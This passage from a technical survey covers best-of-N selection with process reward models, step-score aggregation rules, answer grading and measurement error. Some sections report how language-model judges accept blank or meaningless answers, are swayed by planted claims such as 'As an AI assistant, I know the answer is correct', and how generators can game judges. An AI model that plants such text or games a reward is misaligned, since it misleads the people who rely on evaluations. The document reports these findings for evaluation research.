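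When a reward model gives longer steps higher scores, that bias adds to the product's bias toward chains with fewer steps. A chain written as three long paragraphs therefore tends to score higher than one with the same content in twelve short lines. Using the minimum step score avoids the direct penalty for having many steps, but a wordier version of a faulty step can still raise the chain's score.

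Scorers differ in how they treat wordiness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used shorter and longer versions of correct answers to mathematics questions to test reward models that score whole answers. An older model rewarded wordiness, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it. PRMs may vary in the same way, so the direction of the bias needs checking for each one.

### Early tests of the rules

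In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared the product of the step scores with their minimum, using 1,860 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems. They also had to decide how to count neutral labels, which labellers could give to a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Their PRM predicted a probability for each of the three labels. If a step's probabilities are 0.70 for positive, 0.25 for neutral and 0.05 for negative, its score is 0.95 when neutral counts as positive and 0.70 when it counts as negative.

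| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results are 0.8 points apart, or four problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor, and the differences are too small to show that one rule is better. When two rules give different outcomes on d problems, the standard error of the difference in the number solved is about √d. If the best and worst rules gave different outcomes on only 16 problems, the standard error would be four problems, as large as the gap itself.

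They made this comparison on the same test problems as their main result, then used the best-scoring combination for the rest of the work. This can have raised the reported 78.2% only slightly, since the lowest of the four figures was 77.4%. If the rules differed more in accuracy, choosing among them on the test problems could exaggerate the result more.

A year later, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, compared seven rules on MATH500: the four common ones, the maximum, and two averages of transformed scores. One averages the odds, r/(1 − r), and the other averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. Their generators were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model. They trained both the generators and the PRMs only on easier problems.

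Averaging transformed scores can give very different results from the ordinary mean. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, while 0.97 has odds of 32 and 0.70 has odds of 2.3. Chain B's average odds are 67, compared with 32 for chain C and 19 for chain A, because chain B's two very high scores outweigh its doubtful step. If we average the log-odds instead and convert the result back to a probability, chain C is ahead again, at 0.970 against 0.966 for chain B.

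Sun and colleagues found that the minimum step score generally worked well for best-of-N and the product for weighted voting. Using only the last step's score did poorly for PRMs trained on human labels, but much better for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels or on a mixture of step labels and final-answer labels.

### "Last" and Monte Carlo labels

Zhang and colleagues gave a reason for this pattern in January 2025. Monte Carlo estimates for successive steps overlap, so they should not be multiplied. A low early estimate may also mean only that the problem was still hard at that point. The final estimate covers the whole solution, so Zhang and colleagues recommend "last" for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, they recommend the product or the minimum.

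Suppose a correct chain takes an unusual route that the completer can rarely finish, and its step scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. A wrong chain takes the usual route but makes an error near the end, and its scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The wrong chain ranks higher under the product (0.22 against 0.17), the minimum (0.5 against 0.4) and the mean (0.70 against 0.69). Only "last" ranks the correct chain higher (0.95 against 0.5).

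Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on their pools of eight chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which cover seven benchmarks:

- GSM8K, with grade-school problems
- MATH and OlympiadBench, with competition problems
- Minerva Math and College Math, with university-level problems
- GaoKao 2023 En, with Chinese college-entrance problems in English
- MMLU STEM, with multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics

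Eleven PRMs scored the same chains. The table shows the seven whose training labels are clearest. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, and the final column leaves out MMLU STEM.

| PRM | Training labels | Last | Product | Minimum | Best rule without MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | Last (63.5) |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | Last (63.9) |
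| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | Product (64.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | Last (65.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | Minimum (64.7) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | Product (66.4) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 | Product (67.3) |

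The recommendation to use "last" holds for only one of the four PRMs trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, "last" is the worst of the three rules, 1.8 points below the product.

Much of the disagreement comes from MMLU STEM, where "last" did worse than the product for ten of the eleven PRMs, possibly because the final step of a multiple-choice solution often just matches a result to a letter, so its score contains little information about the reasoning. Without this benchmark, "last" was the best rule for three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs, although its lead for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was less than 0.1 points. On OlympiadBench, "last" was the best rule for all four.

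Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, and also ran both generators on three Chinese benchmarks. For the four Monte Carlo PRMs, "last" came first in only two of the 16 comparisons of average accuracy, both with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd. The largest gap was again on MMLU STEM, where RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B reached 67.1% with "last" and 83.4% with the product when selecting among the larger generator's chains.

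The other half of the recommendation has better support. For the three PRMs in the table trained on human or judge-filtered labels, the product or the minimum beat "last" in ten of twelve averages and tied it in one. The argument about what the scores mean holds if a PRM has learned exactly what its labels measure. But a PRM trained on noisy Monte Carlo labels may respond to visible mistakes, and its final score may be less reliable than the argument requires.

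The choice of rule can also change which of two PRMs does better. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B is 0.6 points better than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd under the product, but 2.3 points worse under "last". Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats the majority vote's 66.2% under the product but falls just short of that under "last". For EurusPRM-Stage2, which learned from final-answer labels, changing from "last" to the minimum adds 4.1 points, more than most of the differences between PRMs in the comparison.

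Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of the mean, with a language-model judge instead of a PRM. The judge marked each step as right or wrong, and they selected the chain with the highest share of right steps. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge, this reached 65.5% on the seven benchmarks. A knockout tournament in which the same judge compared whole solutions in pairs reached 66.6%. The share of right steps can't separate two chains whose steps are all marked right, which may account for part of the gap.

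No rule has become standard since then. Papers from 2026 use the final step's score, the product or the minimum. A best-of-N result is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce unless the paper states its rule and how it split the chains into steps.

### Choosing a rule

Trying several rules costs almost nothing, because the PRM needs to score each chain only once. The remaining work is arithmetic on stored scores. The main risk is choosing the rule that happens to do best on the test problems, which the following procedure avoids:

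1. Set aside problems with reference answers that are not part of the test. They should resemble the test problems in format, since multiple-choice questions can favour a different rule.
2. Fix how the program cuts chains into steps. Remove empty steps, and decide whether a closing line that only states the answer counts as a step.
3. Score the held-out pools once and store every step score. For the product, add the logarithms of the scores instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking and avoids rounding errors in long chains.
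4. Compute best-of-N accuracy under the product, minimum, last and mean, using the same pools and the same N as in the test. Count the problems on which two rules give different outcomes. If there are 25 such problems out of 500, the standard error of the difference is 1 point.
5. If the leading rules are too close to separate, choose by the meaning of the scores. The product or the minimum is the natural choice for a PRM trained on human or judge labels. For Monte Carlo labels the evidence is mixed, so a small lead for "last" on a few hundred problems is weak support.
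6. Check for length bias. Merge neighbouring steps in some chains, split steps in others, and reword a few at greater length. If these changes often alter which chain wins, the rule is responding to formatting, and another rule or a correction for length may be safer.
7. Fix the rule and run the test once. Results under the other rules can appear beside the main one, but should not replace it.

A comparison of PRMs should use the same procedure to choose a rule for each PRM, even if the chosen rules differ. Using one rule for all of them can favour a PRM whose scores happen to suit it.

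## Grading open-ended answers against a reference

After best-of-N selects a chain, a grader decides whether its final answer matches the reference answer. A correct answer can be written in many forms, so the choice of grader can change measured accuracy far more than the choice of PRM. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) graded the same Qwen3-8B solutions to MATH500 problems with three programs and got accuracies of 18.55%, 78.15% and 96.35%.

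### From a finished chain to a verdict

A typical grader finds the final answer in the chain, normalises its notation and checks whether it equals the reference answer. Some graders then send the answers that fail this check to a language model judge. Many papers call a grader a "verifier", but Cobbe and colleagues used that word for a scorer.

A grading program finds the final answer by a convention, such as a last line that begins with "Answer:" or the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. The prompt in the Qwen3 example asked for an "Answer:" line, but the model usually boxed its answer, as it had learned to do in training. The 18.55% result came from a program that searched only for "Answer:". Searching for boxed answers as well added 59.6 points. Taking the last number in the chain as a fallback is risky, because if a chain ends with "24 more pink flamingos than white ones on day 3", the program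 extracts 3 instead of 24.

Normalising removes differences in notation that don't affect the value. The program deletes dollar signs, stray spaces and final full stops, and rewrites `1/2` as `\frac{1}{2}`. One reference answer in MATH is `40,\!000`, which contains a LaTeX spacing command, so a plain 40,000 doesn't match until the program removes the command. These rules can also change an answer's value. For example, deleting the space in "83 1/3" gives 831/3, which is 277.

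The program then compares the two answers as text, numbers or symbolic expressions. Many graders compare symbolic expressions using SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

| Final answer | Reference answer | Same text after normalising | Same number | Same symbolic expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | `\frac{1}{2}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `0.5` | `\frac{1}{2}` | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | (0, 1] | No | Does not apply | Yes, if the program converts inequalities to intervals |
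| {2, 1} | {1, 2} | No | Does not apply | Yes, if the program compares them as sets |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | No | No | Only if the program converts units |
| 83.33 | 83⅓ | No | Within a tolerance | No |

Intervals need careful grading because a single bracket can change the meaning. A program that strips brackets would accept (0, 1) for (0, 1]. The text (1, 2) could also be an interval or a point, and a grader needs the question to tell which. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open grader, handles simple differences in form but is less reliable on ranges made of separate pieces and on several valid tuples.

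Order matters for coordinates but not for the elements of a set. The grader in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* accepts {2, 1} for {1, 2} when the user switches on set comparison. Set comparison matters in practice because many algebra problems have several solutions. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that when Hugging Face moved its public ranking of open models to Math-Verify, scores rose by 4.66 points on average and by 8.27 points in algebra. It attributes the large gain in algebra to better handling of sets and matrices.

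With units, a program that simply deletes them rejects 180 minutes for 3 hours, and accepts 3 minutes.

The last row of the table requires a decision about rounding. The answer 83.33 falls short of 83⅓ (250/3) by 1/300, a relative difference of 0.00004, so a grader with a relative tolerance of 0.0001 accepts it. But the same tolerance accepts 10,001 where the reference is 10,000. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found this fault in one of four graders. That grader rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. A safer rule is to require exact equality for whole numbers and to accept a decimal only if it is the reference value correctly rounded to a set number of places. If the problem requires an exact value, 83.33 should count as wrong.

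Some equivalent answers fail all these tests. In one example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the rules rejected a chain's answer of 45° when the reference was π/4. A small DeepSeek model acting as a judge converted the units and accepted the answer. The usual prompt gives the judge the reference answer, the extracted answer and often the question, with an instruction to decide whether the two answers are equivalent.

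### Free text, proofs and rubrics

A short reference answer makes grading cheap, but it tests only the result, so right answers reached by wrong reasoning also pass.

Word overlap is a common measure for free-text answers, such as names. It is scored as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the answer is "Marie Skłodowska Curie", exact matching gives 0, while P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The answer "not Marie Curie" also gets an F1 of 0.8. The choice of measure changes reported scores considerably. In question answering with retrieved documents, for example, the system in *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) averages 34.5 by exact match and 44.1 by F1. A model judge can recognise a negation or a paraphrase, but it also makes errors.

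A proof often has no single final answer to compare, so the grader needs a full reference solution or a rubric that lists what earns credit. Under right-or-wrong grading, a proof with one small gap would get the same score as an empty page. For ProofBench, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues collected 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts scored each solution from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that a language model had drafted and experts had checked. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues found that partial credit is subjective and inconsistent without a clear scheme.

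A grading scheme based on one solution can give too little credit to a valid proof that takes another route, even when the judge applies the scheme accurately. Even with a sound rubric, a weak judge makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which a weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of science rubric items and wrongly rejected 4.4%, measured against a panel of stronger models. Proof-checking software such as Lean doesn't need a judge, but it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended problem.

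### Right answers that rule-based graders reject

Most published error rates for these graders come from reinforcement learning research, where the graders decide the reward. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based graders on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. On a sample of 1,000 examples, those verdicts agreed closely with the verdicts of two people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the share of right answers that each grader rejected.

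| Grader | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mainly text matching | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 12% | 53% |

When one of these graders accepted an answer, the answer was right at least 98% of the time. But they rejected more right answers from stronger generators than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only stronger models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge. The measured gain from a better generator can therefore be smaller than the real gain.

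The grader that accompanies PRM800K is also conservative by design. It combines text normalisation with a SymPy equality check. According to its developers, it sometimes rejects right answers, though less often than the original MATH rules, and might occasionally accept wrong ones.

Xin measured such errors without human or model labels by rewriting each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change its value. A grader that rejects a rewritten answer is therefore always wrong. The first results column below covers only the kinds of rewriting that each grader is meant to handle. The second covers all kinds and is calculated from the totals Xin reports.

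| Grader | Accepted, intended kinds only | Accepted, all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade of text, number and SymPy tests | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so naming the library is not enough to identify a grader. In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}` was enough to cause one. Difficult algebra was rarely the cause. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers. A program that silently records a crash as "wrong" would make these cases look like rejections. Real models don't produce these variants in the same proportions, so the table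 doesn't predict the loss on any benchmark.

Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based graders had rejected, 38.5% of which were right. The share of all right answers that were rejected also depends on the generator's accuracy. Assuming the graders accepted no wrong answers, they rejected about 16% of the right answers if 80% of all answers were right, and 63% if only 50% were.

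### Wrong answers that model judges accept

Judges recognise more answers written in unusual forms, but many also accept wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some models mostly err by rejecting right answers. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, for example, rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted ones.

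Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges the question, the reference answer and one of ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". The table shows how often the judges accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
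|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues trained the last of these judges themselves. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judge still agreed closely with human verdicts.

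Huang and colleagues got a very different result for one of these models. Their meaningless symbols fooled Qwen2.5-72B only 0.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 8.3% of the time, so the larger model was safer in their test. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and Huang and colleagues' judge prompt includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, which may explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues also found that judges are much harder to fool when the prompt leaves out the question, though a judge then can't tell whether (1, 2) is a point or an interval. A judge's error rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt.

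Text in an answer can also manipulate the grader. General-verifier, a model trained for grading, marked wrong answers correct in 22.1% of cases when they opened with a claim such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". xVerify-3B did so in only 0.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that xVerify is less susceptible because it outputs a verdict directly, without written reasoning that such text could influence.

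In reinforcement learning, a generator can learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. Best-of-N selection doesn't train the generator, so such outputs should mostly arise by accident. For example, if a chain stops at the token limit without an answer, the extraction program passes an empty string to the judge. It is easy to prevent this by marking such chains as wrong before the judging step.

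A common compromise runs the rules first and sends the judge only the answers they reject. With general-verifier as the judge, the share of right answers rejected fell from Math-Verify's 4.9% to 0.4% on MATH and from 12.3% to 2.4% on Skywork-OR1. The share of accepted answers that were right fell only slightly on Skywork-OR1, from 98.8% to 98.0%. With xVerify-3B, which is much harder to fool, the rejection rates were 0.4% on MATH and 4.2% on Skywork-OR1. The judge never reviews answers the rules accept, so it can't correct a mistake such as accepting 10,001 for 10,000.

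### What the errors do to measured accuracy

Let a be the true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and k the share of wrong answers that it accepts. These are the false-negative and false-positive rates as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines them. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)k

With a = 0.80, m = 0.05 and k = 0.01, this is 0.76 + 0.002, or 76.2%, so grading errors lower the method's measured accuracy by 3.8 points. The next table adds the two MATH500 graders from Gupta and Joshi's survey. For illustration, their error rates are assumed to be the same on easier and harder problems.

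| Grader | Measured when true accuracy is 80% | Measured when true accuracy is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.05, k = 0.01 | 76.2% | 29.2% |
| Rules: m = 0.104, k = 0 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| Judge: m = 0.162, k = 0.336 | 73.8% | 48.7% |

At 80%, the judge looks slightly better than the rules because its two kinds of error partly offset each other. At 30%, it has many more wrong answers to accept, and it overstates accuracy by almost 19 points. The errors cancel exactly when a = k/(m + k), which is 67% for this judge. A correct total at that point would not be evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

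For the same reason, a grader that seems precise on an easy benchmark can overstate accuracy on a hard one. Suppose 99% of the answers it accepts on the easy benchmark are right, the true accuracy there is a = 0.80, and the grader rejects a fraction m = 0.05 of right answers. Then it accepts k = 3.8% of wrong answers. With the same m and k, it would report an accuracy of about 13% on a benchmark where the true accuracy is 10%.

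If m and k are known for similar answers, the formula can be solved for a: a = (measured accuracy − k) / (1 − m − k). For the first grader, this gives a = (0.762 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.80.

### When the errors cancel

If two selection methods choose from the same pools and the grader has the same m and k for both, the constant k cancels when one measured accuracy is subtracted from the other. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − m − k. A true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.88 with the first grader and to 1.0 with the judge. The ranking stays the same, but the smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance.

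Grading errors don't cancel out in a comparison between methods that choose answers in different formats. Suppose two PRMs each select a correct answer on 80% of problems, but one gives higher scores to chains that end in decimals. If the grader rejects 8% of that PRM's correct answers and 2% of the other's, and accepts no wrong ones, the measured accuracies are 73.6% and 78.4%, a 4.8-point difference caused entirely by the grader.

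Changing the generator can have a larger effect. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also graded Qwen3-8B after training that shortened its solutions. Measured accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the grader that looked only for "Answer:" but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. The trained model had started writing plain "Answer:" lines, some of which Math-Verify couldn't read. A second pass for those lines raised the trained model's score to 96.2% and would add at most 0.73 points to the original model's, so the true accuracy had hardly changed.

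Majority voting is especially sensitive to how answers are matched, because equal answers must be grouped before votes can be counted. Suppose that among 12 chains, two answer `1/2`, two answer `0.5`, one answers `\frac{1}{2}`, three answer `1/3`, and the last four each give a different wrong answer. If answers are compared as text, `1/3` wins with three votes. If equal answers are merged, one half wins with five. Best-of-12 doesn't count votes, so poor merging makes a PRM's advantage over majority voting look larger than it is. Poor merging also splits votes in weighted voting.

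Merging answers too generously can also make the groups, and possibly the winner, depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. For example, with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 doesn't match 10,002.

Pass@N is more vulnerable to a grader accepting wrong answers than the accuracy of a single chosen chain is, because the problem counts as solved if the grader accepts any of the N chains. If all 16 chains are wrong and the grader has an independent 1% chance of accepting each, the problem counts as solved 15% of the time. In practice the same wrong answer often recurs and gets the same verdict each time, which lowers this figure, but measured pass@N can still overstate the highest accuracy that selection could reach.

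### Keeping the reference answer away from the selector

Lightman and colleagues selected the solution with the highest score before grading its final answer. This order matters because a selector with access to the reference answer would pick a chain that matches it, so the selector's accuracy would equal pass@N however poor its step scores were.

The reference can also leak in less obvious ways. A model judge that scores chains might have the reference solution in its prompt. A program might discard chains that the grader has marked wrong, or break ties in favour of the right answer. If the program merges answers for voting by checking each one against the reference, it merges all forms of the right answer but not different forms of the same wrong answer, which gives voting an unfair advantage. The program should compare the chains' answers only with each other. It can still remove chains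 that have no final answer, because that doesn't require the reference.

Using reference answers in training is legitimate, but the grader's mistakes then become label errors. Monte Carlo labeling requires grading every continuation. With eight continuations and k = 0.01, a step from which success is impossible still has a 7.7% chance of getting a hard label of "good". Rejecting right answers does the most harm when it happens repeatedly on the same problem. If the grader can't parse the format of a reference answer, it rejects every continuation, and all the correct steps for that problem are labeled "bad". Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight samples for the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it.

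Subtracting two success rates removes some of the grading error. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, train a scorer on how much a partial solution raises other models' success rates, compared with solving the problem from scratch. Suppose the grader rejects a fraction m of correct answers and accepts a fraction k of wrong ones. If m and k are the same with and without the partial solution, the k added to each measured rate cancels, and the measured gain is 1 − m − k times the true one. But if the partial solution leads the models to write their answers in a form that the grader rejects, a helpful partial solution can appear harmful.

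Errors in automatic grading affect human step labels less than outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues used automatic grading to select convincing solutions with wrong final answers for their labellers, and they acknowledge that it misgraded some. If the grader marks a correct solution as wrong, a labeller can still mark every step as correct, so the error wastes effort but doesn't necessarily produce a false label. An outcome reward model (ORM) trained on the same automatic grades would learn the error.

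### Auditing the grader

Checking every verdict by hand is impractical, but checking only the answers on which two different graders disagree should catch most of the mistakes. A rule-based grader and a model judge make a good pair because they tend to err in opposite directions. Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes for this reason.

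Suppose the rules accept 381 of 500 chosen answers, for a measured accuracy of 76.2%. The judge accepts 35 answers that the rules rejected and rejects 5 that they accepted. A person checks all 40 and finds that 25 of the 35 are right and 2 of the 5 are wrong. The corrected count is 381 + 25 − 2 = 404, or 80.8%. If there are too many disagreements to check, the person can check a random sample from each group and scale up the results separately.

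The person auditing the grades should see the question, the reference answer and the final answer, but not the graders' verdicts or the method that chose the chain. The sample should include grader disagreements from every method, since auditing only the PRM's choices would miss equivalent answers that voting counted as different. The audit will also find wrong reference answers. After any fix to the grading rules, the program has to regrade every method's answers, because regrading only one method's would create a new bias.

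Both graders can also be wrong together, so some agreements need checking too. If a person checks 100 of them and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one author independently judged 177 model outputs, 101 that the grading programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and traced no case to a faulty program. The error rate among accepted outputs could still be up to about 3%, which is larger than many of the differences between PRMs.

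## How accuracy changes as N grows

Sampling more chains can never lower pass@N, because a correct chain stays in the pool once the generator has sampled it. Best-of-N accuracy, however, can keep rising as N grows, level off far below pass@N, or rise at first and then fall.

### Coverage and selection

Best-of-N accuracy is the probability that at least one of the N sampled chains reaches the right answer (coverage) times the probability that the scorer picks such a chain when there is one (selection).

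For one problem, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the share of chains that are right. For a benchmark, the formula applies to each problem separately, and using the average p instead can greatly overestimate coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), single chains from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were right 27% of the time on 128 MATH problems. If every problem had p = 0.27, ten chains would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

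If half the problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.04, the average is also 0.27, but ten chains give only 67% coverage. A few chains cover nearly all the easy problems, and after that coverage grows slowly because only the hard ones are left. With enough chains, coverage on the 128 problems still reached 98%. Majority voting on the same chains stayed near 43%, so selection caused most of the lost accuracy.

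In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) write that selection succeeds when the highest score among the right chains exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. Both of these scores tend to rise with N. If each chain has probability p = 0.3 of being right, a pool of 100 holds about 30 right chains and 70 wrong ones, and each extra wrong chain is another chance for a mistake to get a very high score. Accuracy would stay at p for every N if the scores were unrelated to correctness, and it would equal pass@N if every right chain outscored every wrong one.

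### A scorer that only passes or rejects

The simplest scorer between these extremes either passes or rejects each chain. Suppose 30% of chains are right, and the scorer passes 90% of the right chains and 20% of the wrong ones. The procedure picks at random from the chains that passed, or from all N chains if none passed.

| N | Pass@N | At least one chain passes | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
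| 1 | 30% | 41% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 65% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 88% | 58% |
| 8 | 94% | 99% | 65% |
| 16 | 99.7% | almost 100% | 66% |

Of all chains, 27% are right and pass (0.3 × 0.9), and 14% are wrong and pass (0.7 × 0.2). A passed chain is therefore right with probability 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. A rejected chain is right with probability 0.03/0.59, or 0.05. All N chains fail to pass with probability 0.59^N, so

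accuracy = 0.66 × (1 − 0.59^N) + 0.05 × 0.59^N

Sampling more chains makes it more likely that at least one passes the scorer, but it doesn't make a passing chain more likely to be correct. Accuracy therefore levels off at 66%, the share of passing chains that are correct, even though nearly every pool of 16 chains contains a correct one.

According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), passing wrong chains sets a permanent ceiling on accuracy, while rejecting right ones only slows the rise towards it. The claim about rejecting right chains holds only if the scorer never passes a wrong one. A scorer that passed 45% of right chains and no wrong ones would still approach 100% accuracy. If some wrong chains pass, rejecting right ones also lowers the ceiling. In the example, the scorer passes 90% of right chains and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 66%. Passing only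 45% of right chains would lower the ceiling to 49%, while passing only 10% of wrong chains would raise it to 79%.

The ceiling is also lower on harder problems. With the same scorer and p = 0.05, only 19% of the chains it passes are right. A pool of 100 chains contains a right one 99% of the time, but best-of-100 selects a right one less than 20% of the time.

A pass that comes only after many failures therefore deserves suspicion. Suppose a scorer passes 0.5% of wrong chains. If one chain in 10 passes on some problem, about 5% of the passes are wrong, but if only one in 100 passes, about half are. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had passed and found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Language-model judges underestimated this effect.

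### Why accuracy can fall

A PRM gives graded scores, and best-of-N keeps only the chain with the highest score. Iyengar proves that, for a single problem, accuracy approaches the share of correct chains among those with the very top scores as N grows. That share can be lower than the share among chains with high but not top scores. In the next example, 30% of chains are correct as before, but the scorer sorts the chains into three groups.

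| Score | Share of all chains | Right chains in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1% | 20% |
| High | 29% | 80% |
| Low | 70% | 9% |

A process reward model is a useful scorer for small pools, since most high-scoring chains are right. Larger pools are more likely to contain the rare chains with very high scores, which can be wrong.

| N | Pool contains a very high score | Best-of-N accuracy |
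|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 61% |
| 11 | 10% | 72% |
| 16 | 15% | 71% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% |
| 256 | 92% | 25% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 11. Beyond that, nearly every pool already has a high-scoring chain, and extra chains mainly make a very high score more likely. Chains that score that high are usually wrong. At N = 256, selection is less accurate than taking a single chain at random, and testing this scorer at N = 8 would not reveal the decline.

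Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare choosing the highest-scoring chain to the winner's curse in auctions. The scorer has often overestimated the chain it ranks highest, just as the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most. They derive four possible curves for the true quality of the chosen output as N grows: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

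They state this result for any measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose that 0.01% of all chains in the example, taken from the very high group, scored even higher and were all correct. Accuracy would peak near N = 11, fall to about 24% around N = 400, and rise again to 71% by N = 10,000. The four shapes cover the common case in which the share of correct chains changes direction at most once as the score rises. Average accuracy over many problems can also change direction more than once, because different problems peak at different N.

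Whether a high score is a more reliable sign of a correct answer than a simple accept decision depends on the scorer and the subject. Iyengar chose among chains from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using a score that combines many weaker scorers. On MATH500, the top-scoring chain was right 86 to 93% of the time for N between 4 and 64, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected chains. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring chain was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% when using a single judge call per chain.

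### Measured declines

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy clearly rose and then fell as N grew. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with a general reward model, which scores whole answers instead of steps.

| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
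| MATH500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The accuracies on MATH500 and BigBench-Hard are surprisingly low for this generator, possibly because of a problem with answer formats or grading, so GSM8K is the most informative of the three benchmarks. With two other small reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as N grew.

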